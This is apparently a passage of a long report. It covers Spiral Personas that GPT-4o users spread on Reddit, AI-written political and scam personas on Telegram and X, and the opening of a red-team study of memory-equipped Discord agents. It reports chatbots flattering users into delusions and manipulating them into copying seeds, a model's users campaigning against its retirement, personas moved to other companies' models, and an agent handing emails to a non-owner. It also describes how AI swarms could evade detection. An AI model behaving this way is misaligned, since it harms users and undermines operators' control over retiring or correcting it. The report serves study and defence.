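In spring 2025, many people began posting in other parts of Reddit to introduce chatbot personas that they believed had woken up. Nobody seems to have planned these posts, whereas the Zurich researchers decided what their accounts would do. Adele Lopez, a software engineer, described the pattern that September in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. She called them Spiral Personas because so many of the personas wrote about spirals.

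Most of these personas came from private chats with GPT-4o, then the default model in OpenAI's ChatGPT. They couldn't post on Reddit, so their users had to copy their words there, much as a member of a group chat might paste in an answer from a private chatbot.

### From a private chat to a public forum

In the typical case Lopez describes, a heavy ChatGPT user reports in April 2025 that their AI has "awakened". Some weeks later, the user introduces the persona on forums about AI sentience, posting a long manifesto by the persona with a short preface of their own. The user then posts less about their earlier interests. The model writes more and more of the posts, which the user and persona sign together as a "dyad". Some users also start a project, such as a subreddit, a Discord server, a website or a campaign for AI rights.

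Many projects also spread two kinds of text. A seed, usually a paragraph or two long, is meant to evoke a similar persona when somebody pastes it into a chatbot. A spore is a record of one particular persona, meant to restore it in a new chat or on another company's model. In an informal test, Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, GPT-4o's successor, and got roughly the right kind of persona about half the time. This suggests that a persona can appear without a long relationship or GPT-4o.

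Users also copied replies back and forth between their chatbots so that two personas could converse in Reddit comments. Lopez's follow-up article of March 2026, CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, quotes a comment by one user: "We are being used as copy and paste bots".

A persona could recruit its user to act for it, and the user could then recruit other people. The evidence for the second step is weaker. In the comments under her post, Lopez described subreddits with about ten subscribers, where only the founder posted and hardly anyone voted. People rarely wrote about anybody else's AI, and some were upset to find that other users had the same supposedly unique insights.

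Some users worked together to spread their ideas on Reddit and Discord, according to a Rolling Stone report quoted in The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into*. Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising* reports that Lopez rejected the word "cult" when she spoke to Rolling Stone. She said that people were organising themselves around the AI systems and that the systems were not coordinating.

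### One case from seed to project

Complete transcripts are rare, but Lopez found one that seems to cover the whole path from private chat to public recruitment. The chat began with a seed, and the model immediately answered as a Spiral Persona. More of the usual themes appeared as the chat went on. The user then started a project, apparently to spread seeds to other people. He said this all happened within 24 hours, but the transcript is about 100,000 words long and seems to cover several weeks.

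Lopez thinks the persona manipulated the user quite aggressively into starting the project. The model wrote the messages she interprets as manipulation, but he chose to paste in the seed, keep talking and publish seeds afterwards. She also warns that he may have had special instructions, stored memories or earlier chats that the transcript doesn't show. And because he began with a text designed to evoke such a persona, we can't tell from this case whether GPT-4o would have produced one by itself.

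A woman told Michigan Public (2026) that she was using ChatGPT for her screenplays in spring 2025 when, without her raising the subject, it wrote that she had created a way for it to communicate and that it had been with her through lifetimes. She thought this was crazy. The chatbot repeated the claims and added that she was 42,000 years old, and with repetition the story began to seem possible to her. She was recalling this many months later, and the Reddit user's mistake about 24 hours is a reason to be careful with such memories.

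*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, provides some better evidence about the model. One rater noted that GPT-4o had claimed consciousness and told the user "stay with me". Another wrote that GPT-5 had calmed the user's more delusional impulses and avoided claiming to be conscious. A third at first thought that GPT-5 was reinforcing a delusion, but on rereading found elaborate language that kept repeating the same content. These examples don't show how often each model behaved this way, but they suggest that the choice of model made a difference.

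### What 115 cases can show

Lopez looked through hundreds or perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts by hand, without AI tools. By the time she answered readers' questions, she had recorded 115 cases and gone through about half of a directory of relevant subreddits. She guessed that there were 2,000 to 10,000 cases in total, though in another reply she put the upper end in the tens of thousands.

Public posts can't show how common these personas are, because they leave out everyone who has one and never writes about it. One reader argued that if people with Spiral Personas are like most people, who post little or nothing online, there could be more than a million of them. A few thousand is more plausible if the personas are good at getting people to post. The 115 cases are consistent with either estimate.

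OpenAI estimates that 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of mania or psychosis, according to a January 2026 Michigan Public report. This figure doesn't measure how common Spiral Personas are either, because Lopez considers psychosis the exception among her cases, and someone can become manic while using ChatGPT without ever meeting such a persona.

In the CivAI article, Lopez writes that a project followed in "about 30% of cases". She gives no table, no rule for what counts as a project and no total. If she means the 115 recorded cases, the figure would be about 35 projects. Her original post called projects "a very consistent development", which sounds like considerably more than three in ten. (She also wrote "30%-ish" in the comments there, but that was her estimate of how many of the accounts were new.)

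The sample probably contains too many founders, because someone who starts a subreddit and posts seeds all over Reddit is much easier to find than someone who writes one post and stops. Lopez may also have missed projects on Discord or private websites, which would bias the figure the other way. The 30 per cent therefore applies, at most, to people who posted about a Spiral Persona and whom Lopez happened to find.

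### Parasites without intentions

Lopez calls a persona parasitic if it harms its user and its behaviour also helps it persist or spread. The persona doesn't have to intend either effect. The essay *Persona Parasitology* strengthens this argument by treating the underlying pattern of text as the parasite and the persona as a symptom.

ChatGPT takes part in so many conversations that a few will happen to produce text that encourages people to save or post it. People copy these texts and forget the rest. When others paste the copies into their own chatbots, the models write similar texts, some of which people copy again. The texts people are most likely to copy become more common, even if no model, persona or person was aiming for that. A persona can therefore be friendly and honest and still be part of a pattern that harms people, so its apparent kindness is no reason to trust it.

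The essay also makes predictions based on biology. A pattern that spreads through a long private relationship should be fairly mild, because it depends on the user staying well enough to come back. A pattern that spreads through a burst of public posts can do more damage. One that spreads through the training data of later models could be the most harmful, since it depends on the user only until the manifesto is online. If selection is strong, distinct variants should appear by late 2026, and subtler ones within months of any attempt at suppression. The essay treats it as evidence against strong selection if the personas still look much the same by late 2026.

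It is now late 2026, but testing these predictions would require a dated collection of seeds and spores that shows which ones people copied. Lopez's two articles don't include one.

The argument also depends on heredity, because selection can improve a text only if its copies resemble it. Another reader of Lopez's post doubted that they do, and compared seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold in a way they already could. If a model readily turns into a Spiral Persona, a seed just triggers the change and passes on very little. Lopez's own observations suggest this too, since she writes in the CivAI article that the behaviour usually appeared spontaneously. The tiny subreddits also suggest that most seeds attracted few people. Researchers could test for selection by giving one model seeds from different months and checking whether the later ones work better. Without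 such a test, parasitism coherently explains how the personas could have spread, but there is little evidence that selection shaped them.

Lopez considered other interpretations, including that the personas were friends with real needs or that they were a first, clumsy attempt at a takeover, but she thought unintended parasitism was the most likely. When a reader questioned her claim that most cases were clearly harmful, she agreed that she might have overstated it and edited the post. In the CivAI article, she again writes that most cases seem to be harmful, but she gives no figures.

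### Flattery and shared fiction

A simpler explanation starts with sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users and validate their opinions. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes, and shows that even this user can become confident of something false.

In an invented example, someone gives a 10 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 9) to the idea that their chatbot is conscious. They assume the chatbot is twice as likely to give a supportive answer if it is conscious, so each supportive answer doubles the odds. After five, the odds are 32 to 9, or about 78 per cent. The arithmetic is correct, but the answers should not have changed the odds, because the chatbot would have given them whether or not it was conscious.

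The timing of the surge in awakenings fits sycophancy as a cause well, though not perfectly. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in late April 2025 because its answers were too flattering, but Lopez places the surge at the beginning of that month and therefore suspects an earlier update, from 27 March. ChatGPT also gained the ability to remember past chats on 10 April, which was too late to have started the surge but may have kept personas going from one conversation to the next.

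Flattery explains why a chatbot keeps agreeing that it is awake, but not why so many personas wrote about spirals, recursion and resonance. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026), a critique of Lopez's post, offers a plausible explanation. The big models are trained on largely the same text, and since spring 2025 people have been copying Spiral posts and seeds from chat to chat. Given a suitable opening, the models continue a story that they were all trained on in some form. The critique describes user and persona as writing this story together, in a version that flatters both.

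One of Lopez's readers tried something similar with a program that generates new-age nonsense. Two models answered its output with more mysticism, but did not respond this way to scrambled passages from esoteric books. In this very small experiment, a coherent mystical passage was enough to elicit a mystical reply. The critique proposes a better test, which is to train two otherwise identical models, one with the Spiral posts and one without, and compare what they write about the gap between chats.

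The story may also come from the users. Lopez lists an interest in mysticism among the strongest predictors of having a persona, along with heavy cannabis or psychedelic use and mental illness. But she had no comparison group of Reddit users without personas, so these are impressions. A few personas opposed the Spiral ideas, and she thinks they were mirroring their users.

Users' interests can't fully explain this, however. The CivAI article cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 drifted strongly towards spiritual themes when it talked to itself, with no spiritual seeker in the conversation. The models probably tended to write this way, some users welcomed it, and sycophancy kept both going. This could have happened without selection among seeds, although selection could also have contributed.

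### Helping a being that seems to suffer

None of this does much to explain why someone would run a Discord server for a chatbot. A reader of Lopez's post suggested that these people were trying to help. Anyone who believed that a conscious being was trapped in ChatGPT, and that posting strange texts would help it, would have a good reason to post them. The reader compared Lopez's approach to a study of Christianity that counts Bibles but never mentions what Christians believe.

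The texts give readers reasons to pity the personas. Many personas write of an "ache", which seems to refer to having no continuity between chats, and users' proposed bills of rights for AI often include memory and continuity. Lopez thinks one would expect this word if the personas were sentient. According to the critique, its use by different models is not independent evidence, because the models have overlapping training data and their users read each other's posts. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), one user came to believe that the chatbot was being "tormented". The chatbot then persuaded the user that they were in danger too, because they had discovered something that others wanted to suppress.

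Lopez answered that good motives don't make a relationship harmless. She also thought the chatbots had inflated people's sense of their own importance, which drove them as much as altruism did. Another reader objected that many had probably felt that important before they talked to the chatbots.

The altruism and parasitism explanations can both be true, since people will want to copy a text that arouses pity. But they suggest different responses. Someone who runs a server out of pity might stop after learning how easily a model can write about pain, while someone who depends on the flattery may need other company more than information. Interviews could show which kind of person is more common, but Lopez worked mainly from posts, many of them written largely by the model.

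### Bans and new homes

Forum moderators were among the first to intervene. In 2025, the moderators of r/accelerate, a subreddit of AI enthusiasts, announced that they had banned "over 100" people who believed they had made an incredible discovery, created a god or become one. According to 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions*, one moderator blamed language models for reinforcing "unstable and narcissistic personalities". Some of these people had Spiral Personas, but the moderators didn't say how many in their announcement.

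A forum ban protects the other members but doesn't affect the user's private chat with the chatbot. Lopez reports that ordinary subreddits quickly shut down Spiral posts, but this seemed to deter the posters very little and often prompted them to found their own subreddits. If she is right, moderation helped create these communities, though some people would no doubt have founded them anyway.

Bans may also have moved people away from anyone who disagreed with them, since a subreddit with one active member has nobody else to disagree. One user quoted in the CivAI article said they now talked to almost nobody but AI because of bullying on a ChatGPT forum.

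Spores let users keep a persona after losing the model it ran on. One commenter on Lopez's post had asked a chatbot to condense itself into a short text, mainly to save space, and then pasted the text into Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, models from four other companies. The commenter reported that all four took on the persona, while OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, tended to drop it. This commenter decided to move the persona, but Lopez writes that in other cases the model often seems to have suggested the move.

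With a spore, users do by hand roughly what OpenClaw's persona and memory files do automatically. Because the persona is stored as text, a company can't delete it by retiring a model, but it can make the next model less willing to play the part. Users judged the transfers by how closely the new persona resembled the old one, though two models given the same character description will sound alike anyway.

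Some people left on their own, and Lopez says this was most often because the chatbot had told too blatant a lie. One user in the CivAI article had believed for six months that ChatGPT might be conscious, until a newer Claude model challenged ChatGPT's claims. ChatGPT then wrote that it had only been trying to please. Lopez points out that this confession may have been as sycophantic as the earlier claims, so it doesn't establish what the persona was. Others found human company, as in the peer support group described in Michigan Public's January report, whose members had spent hours in rambling conversations with chatbots that continually affirmed them.

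### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests under the hashtag #keep4o began within hours, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option. Wu (2026) describes what followed in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. In September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. Four days later, it withdrew the version for outside developers that was updated to match the one in ChatGPT.

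Human supporters resisted the intervention, and their resistance kept GPT-4o available for about six more months. The protest extended well beyond the Spiral communities. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts during the first nine days. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work or practical tasks (6 per cent did both). Many also objected that OpenAI had taken away a choice they had paid for, which Lai links to protests framed in terms of rights.

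*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests reading the campaign as grief rather than a rational assessment of what users had lost. That reading may fit many of the posts about companionship, but it doesn't fit a designer whose working method stopped functioning overnight, and it makes the demand for a choice of models sound less reasonable than it was. Wu, who collected 61,846 original posts from August 2025 to March 2026, also found a wide range of complaints, including some about changes to GPT-4o while it was still available. Neither study counts how many protesters had a Spiral Persona.

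An OpenAI employee said on X that many of the private messages asking for GPT-4o's return were "clearly written by 4o", according to the CivAI article. But people who wrote everything with GPT-4o would presumably have used it for these messages too, and drafting a message on request isn't recruitment. To show recruitment, researchers would need chats in which the model brought up its own retirement and asked for help. Lopez at first thought that GPT-4o had been lucky to inspire such a campaign. She has since become less sure, and expects later models to learn from their training data that the tactic works.

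The campaign matters for safety even if GPT-4o had no aim of its own. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. A company that discovers a serious fault in such a model may have to withdraw it against the wishes of the people most affected by the fault. Public comments by OpenAI's staff did not always help. Wu reports that in November 2025 the same employee called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and publicly hoped it would die soon.

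OpenAI was the operator throughout. It released the updates, added the memory, restored GPT-4o and retired it, though nothing suggests that it wanted ChatGPT to found communities. According to Wu, the most recent fixed version of GPT-4o that OpenAI offers developers dates from November 2024, several months before the surge in awakenings. Researchers outside the company therefore can't rerun the versions involved in most of Lopez's cases.

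By March 2026, about half of the accounts Lopez was tracking had stopped posting Spiral material. She connects this with the removal of GPT-4o in August 2025, but the model was back within days, and people also lose interest, get banned or move to places she wasn't watching. She had also seen new cases begin after the removal. In August 2026, *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* treated the spiral communities as an example of changes in belief that may never become clinical problems. Some members look back on GPT-4o's most sycophantic period as the turning point, but the paper notes that no one has yet measured how many people changed their beliefs then.

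## AI-run personas in political communities on Telegram and X

Nobody seems to have planned the Spiral communities on Reddit, but the operators of fake political accounts deliberately pick an audience, invent a persona it will trust, and have a language model write the posts. One of the best-documented cases is @americanpatriotus, a Telegram channel that had about 17,000 subscribers when the security company Trend Micro investigated it in 2026.

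### The false veteran

According to Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona*, the American veteran who appeared to run the channel was a Russian speaker working alone. The researchers came across his server, where they could read his scripts and his instructions to Google's Gemini models, so they know much more about how he worked than investigators can usually learn from posts.

He wrote for supporters of Donald Trump and followers of QAnon, a conspiracy theory in which secret allies in the military are fighting a corrupt elite. Only administrators can post in a Telegram channel, although they may let subscribers comment underneath, so the 17,000 people were more of an audience than a group.

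The operator created the channel on 6 February 2021, a month after the attack on the US Capitol, when Facebook and Twitter were removing many QAnon accounts. Until the end of 2022 he mostly forwarded posts from two channels that promoted fraudulent cryptocurrency schemes. From January 2023 to September 2025 he posted links to mainstream news stories with a few QAnon keywords. He began using AI-generated images in September 2025, started publishing posts written entirely by AI in early 2026, and added a chatbot on 4 April 2026.

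A Russian hacker ran a MAGA Telegram channel for more than four and a half years before he used any AI in it. Trend Micro found his server in May 2026, a few months after the AI-written posts began. TechRadar's *A Russian hacker tricked a 17,000-strong MAGA Telegram channel* claims that he used Gemini for five years, which is impossible because Google released the first Gemini models in December 2023.

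Trend Micro attributes the 17,000 subscribers to the operator's work with Gemini, but it gives no subscriber numbers from before September 2025. Most of the subscribers may have joined before then, while he was still choosing links by hand.

The operator set up the automatic posts in about six hours one night. Gemini analysed the channel's history. His scripts then gave it news stories and prompted it to write as the channel's administrator, in QAnon's cryptic and triumphant style, and to find a "hidden angle" in each story. A report on talks between Trump and Iran became a post about an awakening and a collapsing "control matrix". The scripts normally sent him each post for approval, but he could let them publish without it. He apparently did so that first night, because when he came back about nine hours later they had posted every 20 minutes, with some Russian slang among the English.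 He then had Gemini limit the posts to hours when an American would be awake.

The operator chose the audience, persona and purpose, and Gemini wrote the text. Nothing in Trend Micro's description suggests that the scripts replied to subscribers or remembered them. This was automated publishing, and a persistent agent would have to do much more to take part in a community.

The operator openly tried to recruit people through the chatbot. It posed as a terminal of the Quantum Financial System, an imaginary secret network that some QAnon followers expect to transform global finance. Users could ask it three questions a day for free. Successful referrals earned them higher military-style ranks and more questions, with no limit after 50 referrals. But the bot wasn't working when Trend Micro examined it, and the company doesn't report any successful referrals.

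The purpose was almost certainly money. The operator called his subscribers "mammoths", Russian slang for people who are easy to cheat. He asked Gemini how much he could earn from a "pump-and-dump" once the bot had 5,000 active users. In this kind of fraud, people promote a token and then sell their own holdings. On 9 September 2025 he had also offered subscribers a supposed cryptocurrency wallet that gave him remote control of their computers. Trend Micro found at least one victim whose wallets he had emptied, though his own token earned him no meaningful return. About 1,300 of the channel's roughly 20,600 messages mentioned Russia, Ukraine or related subjects, but none argued for Russian interests.

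He posted the fake wallet months before the first AI-written posts. Trend Micro doesn't say whether the wallet deceived the known victim. If it did, the fraud relied on trust he had built while running the persona by hand.

### The argument about AI swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025), by Schroeder, Cha and 20 colleagues, describes a far greater danger than one man with a few scripts. The paper, which *Science* published in January 2026, defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals in varied styles, adapt to people's responses, need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms.

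The argument is roughly that an operator could start many agents with different personas. The agents would map who talks to whom, pick out communities that seem vulnerable, and join them with suitable slang and opinions. Because each agent would write and post differently, detectors that look for copied text or synchronised timing would miss them. The agents would also test many versions of a message and share with each other the ones people respond to. By staying for a long time, they might slowly change a community's language and its sense of what is normal.

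Agents can manufacture a consensus with enough accounts that seem independent, even if their arguments are no better than anyone else's. Suppose ten people comment on a local proposal, three in favour and seven against. An operator who adds fifteen supportive comments raises apparent support from 30 to 72 per cent, though nobody has changed their mind. Some readers may then reconsider, and some opponents may keep quiet.

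The Singapore experiment with several AI agents gives this step some support, even though its participants knew the agents were AIs. People who believe the accounts belong to neighbours would presumably give more weight to the accounts' agreement.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues say the harms depend largely on whether platforms reward engagement more than authenticity, and that people may protect themselves by moving to smaller communities or relying on news outlets that verify their reports. They also suggest defences, mainly detecting coordination and verifying accounts. But an operator might even gain from getting caught, because people who know about fake accounts may start to accuse real users of being fake.

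### Fake accounts that promoted each other

One of the 22 authors, Filippo Menczer of Indiana University, had already studied a network that used a much simpler version of these methods. For *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023), Yang and Menczer searched Twitter, now X, for the phrase "as an ai language model", which ChatGPT often used when it refused a request. Someone who posts ChatGPT's answers automatically may post its refusals too.

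The search covered October 2022 to April 2023 and returned 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. In a sample of 100 accounts, about three quarters probably belonged to people who were just sharing something ChatGPT had written. Some of the others kept linking to the same three suspicious websites, one of them called fox8.news. Yang and Menczer used these links to find 1,140 accounts, which they named the fox8 botnet.

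The fox8 accounts used stolen photos, including selfies, and mostly promoted cryptocurrency. They also followed, retweeted and replied to each other. The chance that one fox8 account had replied to another was 0.2 per cent, about twelve times the rate among the other accounts that had tweeted the phrase. The average fox8 account had 74 followers, and about 14 of them, nearly a fifth, were other fox8 accounts.

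AI-text detectors couldn't reliably distinguish the botnet from human users, although its pattern of coordination revealed it. Yang and Menczer found it only because its operator hadn't filtered out the refusals. A more careful operator would have escaped this search, so the study can't show how common such networks were. It also doesn't show whether anybody bought cryptocurrency because of the tweets.

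### AI comments inside Telegram discussions

A fake account that comments on other people's posts doesn't have to find its own followers. OpenAI's *Bad Grammar* (2024) describes an early attempt by a network linked to Russia, which posted AI-written comments from at least a dozen Telegram accounts. Its personas included Americans from both sides of politics, who sometimes disagreed under the same post. Very few of the comments got a like or a reply.

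One of the channels where the network's fake Americans commented most was supposedly run by a conservative American veteran, but Facebook's parent company, Meta, had traced it to Iran. The network also seems to have exchanged private messages with someone, but OpenAI thinks this person was a cryptocurrency scammer.

Another network got more of a response. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the American think tank the Atlantic Council, took eleven comments from the network's busiest account and found 247 identical copies posted by 163 accounts. According to DFRLab's *How inauthentic accounts exploit Telegram comments to spread anti-Ukrainian narratives* (2024), real users reacted or replied to many of these comments.

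The largest investigation covers the parts of Ukraine that Russia occupies, where many people depend on Telegram because Russia has blocked Ukrainian television and moved residents to Russian telecoms companies. DFRLab's *Digital occupation* (2025), a joint report with the company OpenMinds, identifies 3,634 automated accounts that posted 316,790 comments in channels for these territories between January 2024 and April 2025. Many comments attacked President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, while others praised Russia or told residents that the authorities were restoring their water and electricity. About a third of the comments were unique. Many combined correct grammar with garbled meaning, which the investigators took as a sign that a language model had rewritten them.

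DFRLab thinks the network was trying to create the appearance of local agreement, not necessarily agreement itself. In the first 110 channels the investigators collected, the automated accounts wrote about 97,000 of 2.9 million comments, or 3.3 per cent. Even with this small share, they could look like a majority under a single post, and people read comments one post at a time. DFRLab shows a post where the accounts wrote five of the six comments. We would need to know how often this happened to judge how much apparent agreement the network created.

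Most of the accounts left isolated remarks without joining the discussion. Their personas weren't stable, and one changed its name from Maria Gorbunova to Xaro. T. But one account tailored its replies to what others had just written. On 11 May 2024, the only day it was active, it posted 1,391 comments in 65 channels and chats, an average of one every 36 seconds for fourteen hours.

Removing the accounts had a limited effect. On 3 September 2024, 124 of them stopped posting, probably because Telegram had blocked them. Within three days, 159 new ones were active. Old comments often stayed up after Telegram deleted the account that posted them.

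DFRLab treats the network as part of Russia's effort to control information in the occupied territories, but it doesn't name an organisation that ran the accounts. The investigators identified the accounts by signs such as very frequent posting and identical comments. They would probably have missed an agent that wrote five thoughtful comments a week.

### Observed steps and forecasts

Daniel Schroeder, the first author of the *Science* article, returned to the subject with other colleagues in October 2026. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, write that there is still no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They distinguish four levels of AI use:

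- In AI-assisted content production, people use models to write, translate or vary messages.
- With coordinated synthetic personas, people direct several accounts that have distinct identities.
- In adaptive multi-agent campaigns, agents change their messages or targets in response to engagement, with less human supervision.
- Goal-revising swarms also change their own intermediate goals and redistribute tasks among themselves.

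By this classification, @americanpatriotus was AI-assisted content production, even though its operator sometimes let the scripts publish without him. The fox8 accounts were probably coordinated personas, though thin ones. The Telegram account that answered people for fourteen hours had one feature of an adaptive campaign, but DFRLab doesn't report that the account's replies changed according to which ones had worked.

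The steps in the swarm argument therefore have very different levels of support:

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Write many versions of a message | Observed by DFRLab in the occupied territories |
| Enter existing communities | Observed by DFRLab in Telegram comment sections |
| Promote each other's accounts | Observed by Yang and Menczer on Twitter |
| Keep one identity for years | A person did this on @americanpatriotus, mostly without AI |
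| Answer people in context | One account for one day in DFRLab's investigation |
| Learn from reactions and share what works | Forecast |
| Coordinate with little human direction | Forecast |
| Change what a community believes | Forecast |

Researchers have built parts of the predicted steps in simulations and experiments. For example, small models on ordinary computers can write political messages in the voice of a given persona. But Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues note that nobody has tested these models in a real coordinated campaign. They expect people and AI to share the work before fully autonomous swarms appear. People would supply local knowledge, judgement and accounts that others already trust, while the models would translate and write large numbers of messages.

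This expectation seems sensible, especially for languages that models write badly. A persona that makes cultural mistakes is easier for residents to spot. But the shortage of data that causes those mistakes also weakens the software moderators use to find such personas.

### How many people the posts reached

OpenAI is unusually well placed to investigate these operations because it can see what a user asked ChatGPT to write and then look for the same text online. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers several operations that the company stopped.

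In an operation that OpenAI named Fish Food, ChatGPT wrote content for Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. A single prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each from a different account. The most viewed, posted by an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, and the least viewed, posted by an account with 827 followers, had 57. OpenAI concludes that the number of followers probably mattered more than the fact that AI had written the text.

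The figures support this, though follower counts don't fully explain the difference in views. The larger account had about 725 times as many followers, but its tweet got about 2,600 times as many views. That tweet may have been better written, or X may have recommended it to people who didn't follow the account. The comparison also covers only two tweets, and the accounts weren't randomly assigned.

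On Telegram, four posts from different accounts matched another batch of comments by the same ChatGPT user. The second post quoted the first, and the fourth quoted the third. To a reader, this would have looked like separate channels taking up each other's points.

Two other operations in the February report reached few people on social media. "Trolling Stone" defended Konstantin Rudnev, the leader of an alleged cult who was in custody in Argentina. Its Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, and their posts usually got fewer than ten reactions, comments or shares. Most of its comments appeared under the operation's own articles. "No Bell" praised Russia's role in Africa on Facebook pages, the largest with about 3,000 followers.

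Trolling Stone and No Bell did better with news websites. Regional outlets in Argentina published some of Trolling Stone's articles, and African news sites published No Bell's articles under the name Dr Manuel Godsin, an academic who doesn't seem to exist. OpenAI rates the spread of influence operations from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale. It put both at the lower end of category 4 because they had reached mainstream media. It rated Fish Food lower, at the top of category 3, despite its much larger social media following. The ratings reflect how far material travels between platforms and communities, not whether readers believed it.

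OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes the International Burke Institute, which presented itself as a community of experts in Israel. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. Operators in Russia used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the site, but the posts typically got few views.

The operation's Telegram channels did better, with about 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. The operators used ChatGPT to write posts for one of them, a German channel called Lahme Ente ("lame duck"), and to make logos for a dozen, including Lahme Ente. OpenAI doesn't say how the channels gained their followers or how many were real. As with @americanpatriotus, crediting AI with the audience would require knowing how large it was before the operators used AI.

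OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) shows how an operator's results can fall short of its plans. Members of a Chinese operation asked ChatGPT to edit a work report about creating trustworthy, lasting personas for Facebook and having the accounts interact to spread their messages. This plan is quite close to what Schroeder, Cha and colleagues fear. But most of the posts OpenAI found from this operation and a second Chinese one got little or no engagement, and OpenAI put the activity in category 1, the lowest.

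### Output, audience, belief and action

A large number of posts is evidence of output, and views or followers are evidence of an audience. Neither shows that anyone changed their mind or did anything as a result. The main cases look very different depending on which of these one measures:

| Operation | Output | Audience | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| @americanpatriotus | About 20,600 messages, with AI-written text only from early 2026 | About 17,000 subscribers | At least one theft, perhaps not through the channel |
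| fox8 | About 150 tweets per account from 1,140 accounts | 74 followers per account on average | No data |
| Comments in occupied Ukraine | 316,790 comments | No data | No data |
| Fish Food | Six tweets found from one batch | 57 to over 150,000 views per tweet | OpenAI found no sign of its planned activities in Africa |
| International Burke Institute | Posts on five platforms | Few views per post, but 10,000 to 20,000 followers per Telegram channel | No data |

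None of these investigations measured belief, so the table has no column for it. Even replies from real users are ambiguous evidence of belief, since people often reply to a comment because they think it is wrong. In the occupied territories, residents may also have good reasons to hide what they think.

A sceptic could argue that AI has made propaganda cheaper to produce but does little to help with the harder task of getting people to read it and trust its source. The results from Fish Food fit this view, and so do the low engagement figures in OpenAI's other reports. The AI persuaders that Hackenburg and colleagues tested had each participant's attention for about 15 minutes, compared with perhaps a few seconds for a Telegram comment, and most of their effect had still disappeared ten months later.

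An older precedent is the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that used human writers to run a large operation on Twitter in 2016. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues cite this result, but they think AI can overcome the limits on cost and speed that held such operations back. They add that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, which measures of opinion and turnout may have missed. But more posts won't help much if they keep reaching the same small group of users.

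The public evidence supports the sceptics on what AI operations have achieved so far, but they have less reason to be confident about what comes next. Most of the known networks were careless. They published ChatGPT's refusals, repeated the same comments or used accounts that OpenAI could monitor. More skilful operators may be missing from the record, although the lack of evidence about them doesn't show that they exist.

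Comment sections also weaken the argument about distribution, because an account that comments in an established channel can reach the audience already there. A new channel has to attract its own subscribers, since Telegram has no home feed that shows people unfamiliar channels. The operator still has to get past Telegram's moderation, but AI can write new comments with little effort, which makes it easier to replace deleted accounts and avoid obvious repetition.

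A small online audience can also matter if it includes people whom others listen to. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues note that only 36 per cent of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, and that radio was the most common source of news across 38 African countries. A journalist who mistakes a few hundred coordinated accounts for public opinion could repeat their claims on the radio, where listeners couldn't see that the accounts looked odd. This route to influence is plausible, but Schroeder and colleagues present it as a risk and don't document a case of a swarm using it.

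Without posting anything false, Telegram could test how bot networks affect readers' beliefs. When it detects a network in hundreds of channels, it could choose at random which channels to remove the bots from first, and researchers could survey readers privately some weeks later. Delaying the other removals by a few days would probably be too short to show much, and with a longer delay Telegram would knowingly leave people exposed to manipulation. People in occupied territory might not answer honestly, even in a private survey.

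Reaching an audience is much easier in a small group chat. In a chat of 30 tenants, an account that the others accept as a neighbour can reach everyone. The investigations of Telegram and X provide little evidence about chats like this, because they mostly covered public channels and accounts, and outsiders usually can't read a private group.

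## Agents with memory on a shared Discord server

For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues put six OpenClaw agents on two Discord servers in February 2026, gave them email accounts and memory files, and invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to make something go wrong. The team could compare the agents' chat messages with their instructions and notes.

Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn shared one server and ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Doug and Mira were on the other server and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

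### Owners and non-owners

Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and could change its permissions. Everyone else who talked to it was a non-owner. In the chat for Marta's apartment building, Marta would be the owner and her neighbours would be non-owners.

This distinction existed mainly as text in the agents' instructions, and the models had no reliable way to check who was who. They carried out most requests that didn't look harmful, whoever made them. Ash gave one researcher a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. (Words such as "agreed" and "refused" describe what an agent wrote or did, which is also how Shapira and colleagues use them.)

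### A secret and a lost email client

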